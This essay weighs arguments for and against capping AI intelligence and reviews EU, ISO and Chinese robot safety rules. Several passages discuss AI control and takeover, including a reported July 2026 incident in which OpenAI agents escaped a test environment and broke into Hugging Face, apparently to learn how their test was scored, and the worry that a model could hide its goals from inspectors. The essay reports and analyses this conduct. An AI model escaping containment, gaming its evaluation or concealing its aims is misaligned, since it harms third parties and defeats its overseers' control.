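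In support of the third premise, Truby argues in *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* that a superintelligence could reason, persuade, write code and strategise better than any human team. Il Foglio's *With AI, slowing down can be harmful* (2026) reports an analogy from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, who says there are very few cases in nature of a less intelligent species controlling a more intelligent one. The analogy is suggestive at best, because no species in nature designed and trained a more intelligent one, as humans would with a superintelligence.

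Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. A nuclear weapon cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist a shutdown, yet in his view the world has only narrowly avoided nuclear disaster. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that licences, liability and sanctions depend on the state's ability to compel obedience, and that a true superintelligence might predict and block any attempt to restrain it. If so, a limit has to take effect before anyone builds the machine.

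A sceptic can answer that nobody has built a machine more intelligent than humans, and that reasoning from first principles is a poor guide to how AI behaves. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, makes this argument in an essay, which the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticises in *Full speed ahead!*. Amodei thinks that people who do not build AI systems every day underestimate how easily a clean-sounding story can turn out wrong. Häggström accepts that there are complications, but wants Amodei to explain concretely why this particular story would turn out wrong, and in a way that is good for people.

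The two sides have had some evidence to argue over since July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's software agents got out of the test environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's report, the company realised on 20 July, a week after the break-in had ended, that its agents were the likely attackers, and then moved to contain them.

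The break-in is good evidence that developers cannot yet keep capable systems from using unacceptable means. It is much weaker evidence that people could not correct a superintelligence, because these agents were not superintelligent and OpenAI could still intervene and later pause some of its training. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments not to wait for another warning shot. "Warning shot" is a reasonable description of the incident, provided that it is not mistaken for proof. The researcher Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Her conclusion, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still seems fair.

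### Losing work and influence to machines that obey

One argument for a limit is that it keeps people necessary. An obedient superintelligence would avoid the control problem but would still leave people worse off. People keep their skills by using them, and they earn money and have some influence over those in power partly because others need their work and judgement. If machines did all thinking work better and more cheaply, nobody would need either, and people would lose some of their skills, income and influence.

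The Statement on Superintelligence lists economic obsolescence and disempowerment among its concerns. Some people in the industry share these concerns. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports. He wants technology that gives all humans more agency, and believes the industry would have to change course to build it.

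Il Foglio accepts most of the premises but rejects the conclusion. Its columnist writes that until 2022 the economy rested on thinking done almost entirely by human brains. He compares the change since then to the invention of writing, or even of language, and thinks people can only adapt. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because writing took over only part of the work of memory, and people still had to do the writing and decide what to do with the text.

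A more practical objection is that governments could share out the gains without limiting the machines. Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, made a similar argument in Robohub's *Does AI pose a threat to society?* (2017). He worried about jobs, but thought the bigger question was how everyone in society could share the wealth that robots and AI create. Taxes or public ownership could replace lost wages, but they would do less to preserve people's influence, because those who live on payments from the machines' owners cannot threaten to strike.

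Job loss is also a weak reason to ban superintelligence. A machine can replace a translator or a warehouse worker if it is cheap and good enough at that one job, so much of the displacement could happen well below the limit. Anyone who worries mainly about work should prefer rules on particular uses, such as a requirement that a person make certain decisions.

### A risk that nobody agreed to

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks the reader to imagine a taxi ride with two close relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The passengers can refuse, as they would in real life.

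One argument for a limit is that nobody may expose other people to a serious risk of death without their informed consent. On this view, developers have no right to build superintelligence, because it would expose everyone on Earth to such a risk and most people have never been in a position to agree or refuse. The argument requires only a modest probability of disaster, so it can persuade people who think superintelligence would probably turn out well.

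This argument is weakest on the question of how much consent is enough. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a blanket ban, so he asks instead for a solid majority of the world's population. But in the taxi example, a two-to-one vote would not entitle the driver to jump. If a majority can consent on behalf of a minority, the argument becomes one about legitimate collective decisions, which an elected government might claim it already has the authority to make. Even so, the majorities of Americans who favor a delay or a ban suggest that developers would struggle to get consent in their own country.

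A similar argument can be made against a ban. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the worry about control, points out that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. If superintelligence could have saved some of them, a ban also risks lives, and nobody has asked the dying whether they agree to it. Medicine suggests an answer. Regulators keep untested drugs off the market even though some patients die waiting. Where they make exceptions for the dying, the patient who takes the drug bears most of the risk, whereas using superintelligence to save one person would put everyone else at risk.

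### What a limit would cost

The main argument against a limit is that it would itself cause deaths. Bostrom argues that superintelligence could cure diseases, reverse ageing, and help to prevent wars and counter new bioweapons, and a limit would delay or prevent all this. He compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient whose condition will otherwise be fatal, whereas some writers liken it to Russian roulette.

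Persuasion suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" in the warnings, which makes the claim much more plausible. AI could help someone design a deadly virus, for example, but it could also speed up the development of a vaccine. The substitution settles little, because the same system could do both. A vaccine is a slow defence, since people have to make and distribute it while the virus spreads.

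Supporters of a ban answer that most of the benefits do not require superintelligence. AI already helps to diagnose disease and speed up science, and UNSW BusinessThink's *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race* notes that none of this required a machine that could outthink humanity. But some benefits might require one, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a worldwide ban, concedes that it would mean giving up beneficial abilities.

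How much people would lose from a limit depends on what weaker AI can achieve. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of human level would quickly reduce death rates, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach patients around the world. This is a good point, but it also applies to drugs that a superintelligence designs, unless regulators waive the trials.

The benefits of robots in care mostly count against a low cap on their abilities, rather than a prohibition on superintelligence. A robot that lifts a patient out of bed needs reliable hands and has to notice when someone is in pain. It does not need to be more intelligent than every doctor, so the prohibition would affect it little. A low cap on its planning ability, however, could make it less safe, because some of its safeguards may depend on the model it uses to plan. The Potsdam participants, who wanted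 insurers to pay for controllable care robots, could consistently support the prohibition and oppose the cap.

### The charge of science fiction

Winfield is impatient with stories of robot uprisings. In 2009 he told a journalist that a meeting on robot ethics was a dull story of scientists behaving responsibly, but a Sunday newspaper ran it under a headline about killer robots. In Robohub he called an out-of-control superintelligence "a fantasy" that might be interesting to discuss in a pub. He wanted people to worry instead about the "rather unintelligent" systems of the day, which were deciding on loans and driving cars, and he recommended dull safety engineering, the kind used in washing machines and aircraft. Much of that advice is still good, but he gave it in 2017, before any AI system could have carried out the Hugging Face break-in.

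Persuasion updates the charge and gives reasons for it, one of which is that computers will not improve themselves without limit. The essay argues that programs have translated instructions into other programs for decades, so an AI that writes code is the end point of a long development, not a frightening new threshold. It adds that almost every real process eventually stops improving. Improvement probably does have a limit, but the control argument requires only that the machine surpass the people who supervise it. Chess programs, for example, presumably have a limit that is far above the level of the best human player.

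The essay also ridicules the idea that AI systems will spontaneously develop their own goals and decide to exterminate humanity, but its opponents' case doesn't depend on a claim that strong. The Hugging Face agents were already taking a test, and they apparently broke in to learn how it worked. *From Slaves to Synths?* describes the extreme case, in which a machine could devastate humanity without malice by pursuing a badly specified objective very efficiently.

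Finally, the essay argues that AI has become more transparent because users can read a chatbot's deliberations in its "thinking" display. Häggström is less confident. He points to growing evidence, some of it from Anthropic, that models are beginning to recognise their situation, and he expects that a misaligned superintelligence might use this awareness to hide its goals or abilities. The display helps an inspector only if it shows the reasoning that actually drives the system.

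Some critics regard the warnings as a business strategy. Il Foglio reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accuse the industry of stoking fear to obtain rules that protect the leading companies from newcomers. Browne, in RUSI, makes nearly the opposite accusation, that company heads now obscure the danger in the hope of avoiding regulation. Either could be right about the motives without changing the risk. Hinton, who does not run an AI company, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams, although this is a judgement and not a measurement.

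### Whether a limit binds only those who obey it

Prohibiting superintelligence in only some countries could make it more dangerous. Laboratories elsewhere, or in secret, could carry on, and the first superintelligence would then come from developers who ignored the rule and who may also care least about safety. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. He also warns that an exemption for national security would move the work into the military, where there is less public oversight.

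Miotti replies to the most common version of this objection, which is about China. He wants a coalition of strong countries, rather than a global regulator, to ban superintelligence at home, seek agreements with other states and deter anyone who continues developing it, using the West's control of the chips that frontier training requires. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees that some nations might proceed recklessly and calls for monitoring and strict enforcement. It cites the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as partial precedents.

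Browne argues in RUSI that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition, because no state would benefit from a technology that nobody can control and that would strip every state of its sovereignty. Such an agreement depends largely on governments believing that nobody could control a superintelligence. A government that believes it could control one has a strong reason to build it first, especially if its rivals have stopped.

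Supporters of a treaty acknowledge that checking compliance would be difficult. Scher (2025), who wants a treaty, writes in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that benign AI work is hard to tell from dangerous work. Bostrom fears that the apparatus needed to enforce a pause could push the world toward totalitarianism. According to the proposal for a worldwide ban, a ban would also carry some authoritarian risk, but this would be smaller than the risk on the present course.

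The objection that a limit binds the honest more than the dishonest is strongest when one country adopts the limit alone. It does not show that every limit is useless, since laws against fraud have the same weakness and are still useful. But society survives a few undetected frauds, whereas a single undetected superintelligence might cause the disaster that the limit is meant to prevent.

### Whether the law can define "more intelligent"

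A limit on intelligence would have to be defined before anyone could comply with it. Persuasion argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement, closer to beauty than to weight, and that people have a range of competencies that may not be measurable at all. A machine that passes a bar exam is not necessarily fit to practise law. The uneven test results of 2026 support the narrower claim that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. But the essay also calls for public experts to test and approve the more powerful AI systems, which would require some way of identifying those systems.

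Campaigners have mostly tried to define superintelligence by what it could do to people. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence* describes the systems Miotti wants to ban as ones that can outsmart and overpower humans. According to Punto Informatico's *Fino a 20 anni di prigione a chi sviluppa una superintelligenza*, a bill from US Congress members Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar covers AI that either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or is capable enough to destroy humanity or deprive it of power.

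Under the wording about "most domains", a regulator must still choose which domains to test and which humans to use for comparison. The wording about destruction doesn't require a measure of intelligence, but a regulator needs a way to detect the ability to cause such destruction before the system uses it. Laws often contain vague terms whose meaning courts gradually settle, but that is harder to accept in a bill under which developers could face up to 20 years in prison. The vagueness is a good reason to replace "more intelligent than humans" with something testable, but not to give up on limits altogether.

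### A rule for weighing the gain against the loss

The arguments about benefits and disaster can be put into one calculation. Let B be the gain if all goes well, L the loss if it does not, and p the chance of disaster. The expected gain is (1 − p) × B and the expected loss is p × L. Going ahead pays only if the first is larger, which means that

p < B / (B + L).

If the loss is 99 times the gain, going ahead is worthwhile only if the chance of the loss is below 1%. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, many experts put the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction at around 10%. At 10%, going ahead is worthwhile only if the loss is less than nine times the gain.

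The rule explains why the taxi and the heart operation lead to opposite conclusions. If each passenger has 40 years left to live, saving five minutes justifies a risk of about one in four million, so the driver's 1% risk is about 40,000 times too high. Bostrom also assumes that the average person has 40 years left, but he compares that with a life expectancy of 1,400 years, which people would have if their yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. They would then stand to gain 1,360 years and lose 40, so the rule permits any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the maximum would fall to 33%.

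*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) comes to a very different answer. It finds that a benevolent planner would accept a one-off risk of human extinction only if it were below 0.28%. The table converts each of these limits into a ratio of loss to gain.

| Highest acceptable chance of disaster | Loss divided by gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.03 | Bostrom, 1,360 extra years of life |
| 33% | 2 | Bostrom, 20 extra years of life |
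| 1% | 99 | the example above |
| 0.28% | 356 | *The Economics of p(doom)*, one-off extinction |

With a range from 0.28% to 97%, the rule cannot settle the dispute by itself, but it does show where people disagree. Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are alive now and leaves future generations for later work. Counting the people who would never be born after an extinction makes L vastly larger. Bostrom also assumes in the main case that superintelligence defeats ageing, and most of B comes from that assumption.

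The rule also leaves out waiting, because it compares going ahead now with never going ahead. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that a delay gives society more time to prepare and solve the problems that superintelligence brings. His co-author Thomas Larsen would like development to take perhaps a decade instead of one year.

Bostrom has a formula for this trade-off. People should wait as long as safety work reduces the danger faster than ordinary deaths use up the benefit. In symbols, the time to launch comes when p has fallen to

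(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, so that r is about 0.69. The best time to launch is then after roughly two years and seven months, when the risk is down to 3.4%. With the same assumptions about how long people would live, merely allowing for a delay has cut the acceptable risk from 97% to 3.4%. If safety work reduces the risk by only 10% a year, waiting achieves less, and the formula recommends a launch after about eight months at a risk of almost 19%.

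So the 97% figure is a poor guide to policy when waiting is possible. Even the shorter delays depend on safety work succeeding at a known rate, and nobody has measured that rate for superintelligence.

Bostrom advises moving quickly until human-level AI exists and then pausing before using it widely, probably for months or a few years. He argues that researchers would learn most at that stage because they could finally study the real system. Marketing AI Institute reports that Dean Ball, a critic of the proposed ban, similarly asks how anyone could prove that superintelligence is safe without first building it. But a pause between building and deployment is only safe if the laboratory can contain what it has built, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from one of the leading laboratories during a test in July.

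*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) would put the burden on builders to show that the risks are manageable. This would determine what happens while Ball's question remains unanswered.

The rule also treats humanity as one person with one gain and one loss. If superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life, someone with five years left should accept a risk of death of up to 80%, but someone with 60 years left should accept only 25%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than those who are comfortable. He also notes that the citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, while extinction would affect every country. Developers may be even worse judges of how much risk to accept. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble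 for humanity, and found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

People care about more than years of life. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter objected that people also want their children to be happy and want to live in a world they understand. The person who replied accepted that people have such preferences. In his introduction to the online version, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, which is sound advice for both sides.

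### Whether a body changes the case

A humanoid can drop a patient or fall on a child. Its body also puts it in places where people are off guard. An August 2026 editorial in Mint warns that AI may soon pass for human well enough to win people over with synthetic flattery and empathy, and that such systems can exploit a person's fears and habits for hidden purposes. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wants to outlaw "fake humans" for this reason, as states outlaw counterfeit money. People would probably become more attached to a machine that has a face and helps them out of bed every morning than to a chatbot.

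Attachment could also distort the debate about limits. In 2017, Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a talking robot in the shape of a woman. In *Dürfen Maschinen denken (können)?*, a German lecture whose title asks whether machines should be allowed the ability to think, Wendland (2022) worries that imitations could become convincing enough to fool lawmakers and inspire campaigns for robot rights. He also asks who would have the mandate to keep a thinking machine stupid. That would be a serious objection to a limit if the machine had experiences, but Wendland reports that almost no researcher in the field expects present digital computers to have them.

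These are reasons for physical safety rules and for honesty about what a robot is, but they hardly affect the argument about control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no bodies, and none of the abilities that frighten Browne, such as self-improvement and copying, requires one. In some ways a body makes a machine easier to control, because a humanoid is in one place, runs on a battery and cannot duplicate itself over a network. A limit that applied only to humanoids would not cover the systems that have so far given the most cause for alarm.

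The two kinds of risk could still combine. For now, there are few humanoids for a hostile program to take over. But if millions of homes had a humanoid that took its plans from a data centre, an intruder who broke into that data centre could gain control of the robots in those homes.

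## Rules for the robots themselves

Engineers and officials were writing safety rules for robots long before anyone drafted a ban on superintelligence. These rules limit how hard a robot may press against a person, require checks of its safety functions and oblige companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. None of the main European, international or Chinese rules caps a robot's intelligence, although the European Parliament raised the subject in 2017 and a Chinese standard now grades humanoids by intelligence.

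### What the European Parliament asked for in 2017

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, for a directive on robots and AI. The preamble to its resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), has one sentence accepting that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term.

The European Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016), by Mady Delvaux, stated much more bluntly that AI could overtake people within a few decades and that, if people did not prepare, this could threaten humanity's control over its own creation and perhaps the survival of the species. Parliament removed the timeframe and the warning before it adopted the text. It kept a passage on the writer Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. Because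 nobody can turn those laws into machine code, Parliament addressed them to the people who design, make and operate robots.

Parliament considered it essential that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times, and it wanted a human surgeon to always make the final decision when a robot helps to operate. The SIENNA participants asked for much the same thing two years later.

Parliament also proposed an EU-wide register of advanced robots, which a new European agency for robotics and AI might run. It left the Commission to work out which robots belonged on the register, but it listed the characteristics of a "smart robot":

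- it gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment;
- it learns from experience (an optional criterion);
- it has at least a minor physical body;
- it adapts its behaviour to its environment;
- it is not alive in the biological sense.

The list does not include a level of intelligence. A robot vacuum cleaner could arguably qualify, while a frontier model in a data centre would not unless someone connected it to a robot.

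The resolution came with a voluntary code of conduct for engineers and a model licence for designers. Designers would fit kill switches, make robots identifiable as robots and get a favourable opinion from an ethics committee before testing a robot in a real environment. Parliament also wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" that records what they do and the logic behind it.

One proposal from Parliament would have held a robot's trainer more responsible for any damage if the robot had more autonomy or learning ability, or had been trained for longer. Compulsory insurance might have covered the cost, as it does for cars. Such a rule makes more capable robots more expensive without forbidding them, so a company with enough money could keep building them.

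Newspapers mostly wrote about the European Parliament's request that the Commission consider, in the long run, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to compensate for any damage they cause. Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU’s draft report on robotics* (2017) complains that headlines about personhood drew attention away from the code of conduct, which it describes as the most important of the recommendations. The complaint is fair, though the code was voluntary and engineers could ignore it.

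### A small consultation and a cautious Commission

Parliament then held an online public consultation, which closed in June 2017 with 298 complete responses, 259 from individuals and 39 from organisations. Of the respondents, 90% wanted public regulation of robotics and AI, but they were far from typical Europeans. *Public consultation on robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (Evas, 2017) reports that 72% of the individuals were men and 65% had at least a master's degree. Respondents had also chosen to take part, so the result mostly describes people who already cared about the subject.

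Joshua New (2017), in *Response to the European Parliament's Public Consultation on Civil Law Rules*, objected that the consultation's questions seemed designed to elicit support for a policy based on fear. Even so, most respondents had a positive view of the technology. *Europeans Express Positive Views on AI and Robotics*, by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, reports that most respondents worried about a possible threat to humanity, but the percentages on Evas's slides appear to show that fewer than half had this worry and slightly more than half worried about privacy. Among those who wanted regulation, 96% preferred EU-wide or international rules to national ones.

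The Commission had already replied in May 2017, agreeing that the law should make clear who is liable when a robot causes damage. According to the National Law Review, the Commission announced work on product liability and safety, certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and research funding. By October it had proposed no legislation in response. The register and the electronic person never became EU law. Manufacturers of humanoids must now follow two broader laws, one on machinery and one on AI.

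### Machines whose safety software learns

A humanoid robot has powered moving parts, so it counts as machinery under the EU's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023). The regulation replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted EU Machinery Regulation outlining quality of service requirements by Council*.

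Manufacturers can check most machinery themselves, but an independent body must check six higher-risk categories. The European Parliament's official summary, *Regulation on machinery products*, includes among these categories safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. Another category covers machinery with such a system built in.

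The combination of conditions matters more than the intelligence of the software. A small AI model that only recognises a hand in the way and stops the robot's arm could need an independent check, because it performs a safety function. The planning model on the same robot might write better legal letters than a solicitor, but if it has no safety function, this rule does not require an independent check.

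The certification company Intertek (2025) points out that the regulation also has no explicit technical definition of self-evolving behaviour, and that it reaches far beyond what many technologists might at first assume. On a narrow reading, it covers only software that keeps learning after the sale, while on a broad reading it also covers a model that learned its behaviour in the laboratory and then stays fixed. The difference matters a great deal for humanoids, because a supplier can keep changing a robot's behaviour by sending out a newly trained model every few months, even if each model is frozen and never changes by itself.

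Other duties apply to safety software whether or not it learns. Mondaq's *New Machinery Regulation* (2023) explains that safety software sold separately needs its own declaration of conformity and a CE mark, the manufacturer's sign that a product meets EU requirements. CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published* adds that a machine must store data each time its safety software makes a decision. This is a narrower version of Parliament's black box. It would help an investigator find out why a robot failed to stop, but would be less useful for finding out why it decided to go into the bathroom.

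### How the AI Act let go of most machines

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In its original form, these included AI used as a safety component in machinery, so a humanoid's manufacturer would have had to satisfy both the AI Act and EU machinery law.

The EU changed this with an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which it published on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Omnibus moves machinery from Section A to Section B of an annex to the AI Act. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that, as a result, most of the high-risk duties no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must instead write health and safety requirements for AI into the Machinery Regulation. How strict the rules for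 a humanoid's safety software will be therefore depends largely on what the Commission writes.

Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, describes how this came about. Negotiators reached agreement on 7 May, after a dispute over AI in industrial products had nearly wrecked the talks. Parliament wanted to take all regulated products, including toys and medical devices, out of the AI Act, arguing that they already had plenty of rules and that a second layer would be costly duplication. Parliament, which had asked for special laws on robots nine years earlier, was now the institution pressing hardest to leave them to ordinary product law. The two positions are compatible, since Parliament still wanted the product rules to include requirements for AI, but its priorities had clearly changed.

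The Omnibus also postponed the remaining high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that sort job applications, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) still lists machinery among the products with the 2028 date. That is misleading for most humanoids, because the move to Section B exempts them from most of these duties. The 2028 date would matter for a care robot that was also a medical device.

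The Omnibus also makes a smaller change that is more relevant to intelligence, narrowing the definition of a safety component. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI Enters into Force* reports that it excludes systems used solely for user convenience, performance optimisation or general assistance from the high-risk class. "General assistance" describes the purpose of a household robot's planning model well, so a company could make that model far more intelligent without turning it into a safety component, provided the model only helps with chores.

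Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has also required companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system or when a system is reading their emotions. A talking humanoid would presumably fall under the first duty, and an emotion-detecting robot like Pepper under the second. These rules address the deception that many Europeans disliked in humanlike machines, but they do not limit what the machines can do.

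### Robots that can fall over

Laws on machinery set goals, and technical standards supply the details engineers follow. The limits in these standards are mostly physical. For example, Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 Humanoid Safety Standards* notes that the 2025 edition of a standard for industrial robots now includes limits on force and pressure for machines that share space with people.

Humanoids cause an unusual problem for these standards. Cutting the power generally makes an industrial arm bolted to the floor safer. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors constantly correct its balance, so without power it may fall on whoever is next to it. Pressing the kill switch that Parliament wanted designers to fit could therefore injure the person who presses it. To stop safely, a humanoid needs to be able to sit or kneel, which requires some working software.

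According to BSI, the British standards body, the existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks did not address machines that balance actively. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is now writing one that does, ISO 25785-1, which it lists as a committee draft under review. It covers self-balancing robots with any number of legs, wheels and arms, but only in industrial environments. According to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*, the draft leaves out uses such as work in nuclear plants or with molten metal, and the European standards bodies started a project to adopt it in January 2026. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* reports that work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end in the summer of 2028.

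The first standard written for machines that balance like a humanoid will not cover a humanoid in a kitchen. That robot falls under a separate standard for personal care robots, which is 12 years old and also under revision. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) presents the objections of Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, to the proposed revision. It covers identifying hazards and assessing risks in different situations, but for the complications of living with a robot it has no limits, test methods or means of enforcement. Lee is concerned with safety between people and robots and is not asking for a cap on intelligence. Still, a standard without limits on how a robot should behave around an old man is a long way from including a limit on its intelligence.

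Aaron Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, finds that existing standards do not cover balance, emotional influence and users without training. Prather works for the standards organisation ASTM and led a study group at the engineers' association IEEE on how to classify humanoids, how to measure their stability and how people interact with them. Of the three gaps, emotional influence is the most relevant to a limit on intelligence. A robot could stay within every force limit and still talk a lonely person into something, and a more intelligent robot would probably be better at it.

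The people who write these standards are mostly specialists. Novanta, which takes part in the ISO work, describes meetings where manufacturers, safety engineers and technical experts debate the wording for days. They are the right people to decide how a falling robot should land. Whether robots may become smarter than their owners is a different kind of decision, and the process gives those owners no vote.

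### What "safe" means to the people building robots

In November 2026, Rachman and colleagues set out a Google DeepMind view of robot safety based on reliability. People can use a robot only if they can predict what it will do. An error that would be costly in a factory could be deadly in a hospital. In 2017, Parliament had similarly named predictability and "directability" (people's ability to steer the robot) as the basis for working with one.

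The account opens with a story set in a care home in 2036, where humanoids carry coffee and laundry so that the staff have time to talk to the residents. Before each action, the robot imagines several possible outcomes and chooses the safest plan, because it can't avoid an accident, such as spilling a cup of coffee, unless it can foresee it.

This partly supports the objection that a low cap on ability could make robots less safe. A more intelligent planner can foresee more accidents, but it can also find unexpected ways of reaching a goal, which makes it harder to predict. If safety means that people can predict the robot, more intelligence could both help and hurt. The care home is only a story, so testing is needed to find out which effect is larger.

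Critics mainly complain that humanoids are arriving faster than anyone is working out how to make them safe around ordinary people. Prather thinks the human shape raises both expectations and risks, and calls new frameworks urgent. The dates support him, since manufacturers were already shipping humanoids in 2024, before work on the balance standard began. The Google DeepMind account partly supports the critics. It describes forecasts of millions or billions of robots as wildly speculative and predicts that much of the next generation will look less human. The disagreement is mainly about whether companies should wait for the standards, which they have not done so far.

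### China's grades for robot intelligence

China has gone further than Europe in writing standards specifically for humanoids. At the end of February 2026, a national committee released a standard system that covers the whole life of a humanoid robot. The system is a plan that organises many individual standards, some of which are still in draft. According to Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026), more than 120 research institutions, companies and industry users developed it. It has six parts, including one on computing that imitates the brain and another on safety and ethics.

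In May 2025 the China Institute of Electronics published a standard that grades the intelligence of humanoid robots on four dimensions and at five levels, according to China Daily's *First humanoid robot intelligence grading standard released* (2025). SESEC's *China’s First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* reports that a draft national standard for grading the intelligence of robots and other AI with a body was open for comment.

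China's 2025 grades for robot intelligence are meant to give developers and buyers a common language, and to help the industry move from single-function robots towards "intelligent evolution". Companies presumably want their robots to reach higher grades. Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations* says that North America certifies the workspace while China certifies the robot's intelligence, which could easily give the wrong impression that the grades limit how intelligent robots can be.

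A government could use the ladder to set a limit by keeping robots above a certain level out of homes or nurseries. This would at least put a number on the limit, but a company that now wants its robot to score well would want it to score just below the limit. The grade would have to cover the robot together with its planning model in the data centre, and like any other robot certificate, it would need renewing after each major update.

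China also has something like the register that Parliament wanted. The Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) describes a service that can give each humanoid a unique identity from development to recycling, with "ID cards" to follow. Such an identity would help officials trace a dangerous robot. If the record also included every software version, they could find all the robots that received a faulty update.

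### One care robot, from design to update

Suppose a company starts selling a humanoid robot in Germany in spring 2027. The robot fetches drinks, makes the bed and steadies its 84-year-old owner when he gets up from his chair. Another company supplies the robot's planning model and runs it in a data centre.

During design, the engineers have to identify how the robot could hurt him, for example by squeezing his arm or falling on him. They limit the force of the robot's arm with conventional software and train a small AI model to recognise a person in the way and stop the robot. If that model counts as self-evolving, an independent body has to assess it. The engineers can consult the old standard for personal care robots and borrow ideas from the draft that covers balance. The machinery rules do not require anyone to test how well the planning model reasons.

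When the robot goes on sale, the manufacturer declares that it meets EU requirements and attaches the CE mark. The robot has to keep a record of what its safety software decides, and the person talking to it has to know that it is an AI system. Nobody has to enter the robot in a register.

In November the supplier replaces the planning model overnight. The robot can now cook a full dinner, sort the man's pills and argue with his health insurer on the phone. The need for a new assessment depends mainly on whether the update is a "substantial modification" under the Machinery Regulation. Such a change can be physical or digital, but it counts only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk in a way that requires certain protective measures. These are guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety controls, or extra measures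 to keep the machine stable and strong. Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties.

The table applies this wording to four possible updates. The regulation does not apply until January 2027, so the answers are interpretations of the text, and a court could disagree with them.

| What the update changes | New assessment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The robot reasons and argues much better, with the same movements and the same safety software | Probably not | No new physical hazard |
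| The robot starts sorting pills | Doubtful | The danger is a wrong decision, which a guard or a stronger frame would not prevent |
| A new AI model recognises people and stops the robot | Probably yes | The software performs a safety function |
| The robot may lift the man out of bed, using more force | Yes, if the manufacturer had not planned for it | Higher physical risk, which requires new protection |

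The first row is the closest to what people mean when they ask whether robots may become more intelligent than humans, and it is the least likely to lead to an inspection. This gap matters even to people who don't worry about superintelligence, because a robot could give the man the wrong dose of his pills without moving too fast or pressing too hard. Law on medicines or medical devices might cover that case if the manufacturer presented the robot as having a medical purpose.

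The condition about planning leaves another gap, because a manufacturer that announces from the start that its robot will receive new abilities can argue that it foresaw them. Its original assessment should then have covered the risks, but nobody can assess what a model that does not yet exist will be able to do.

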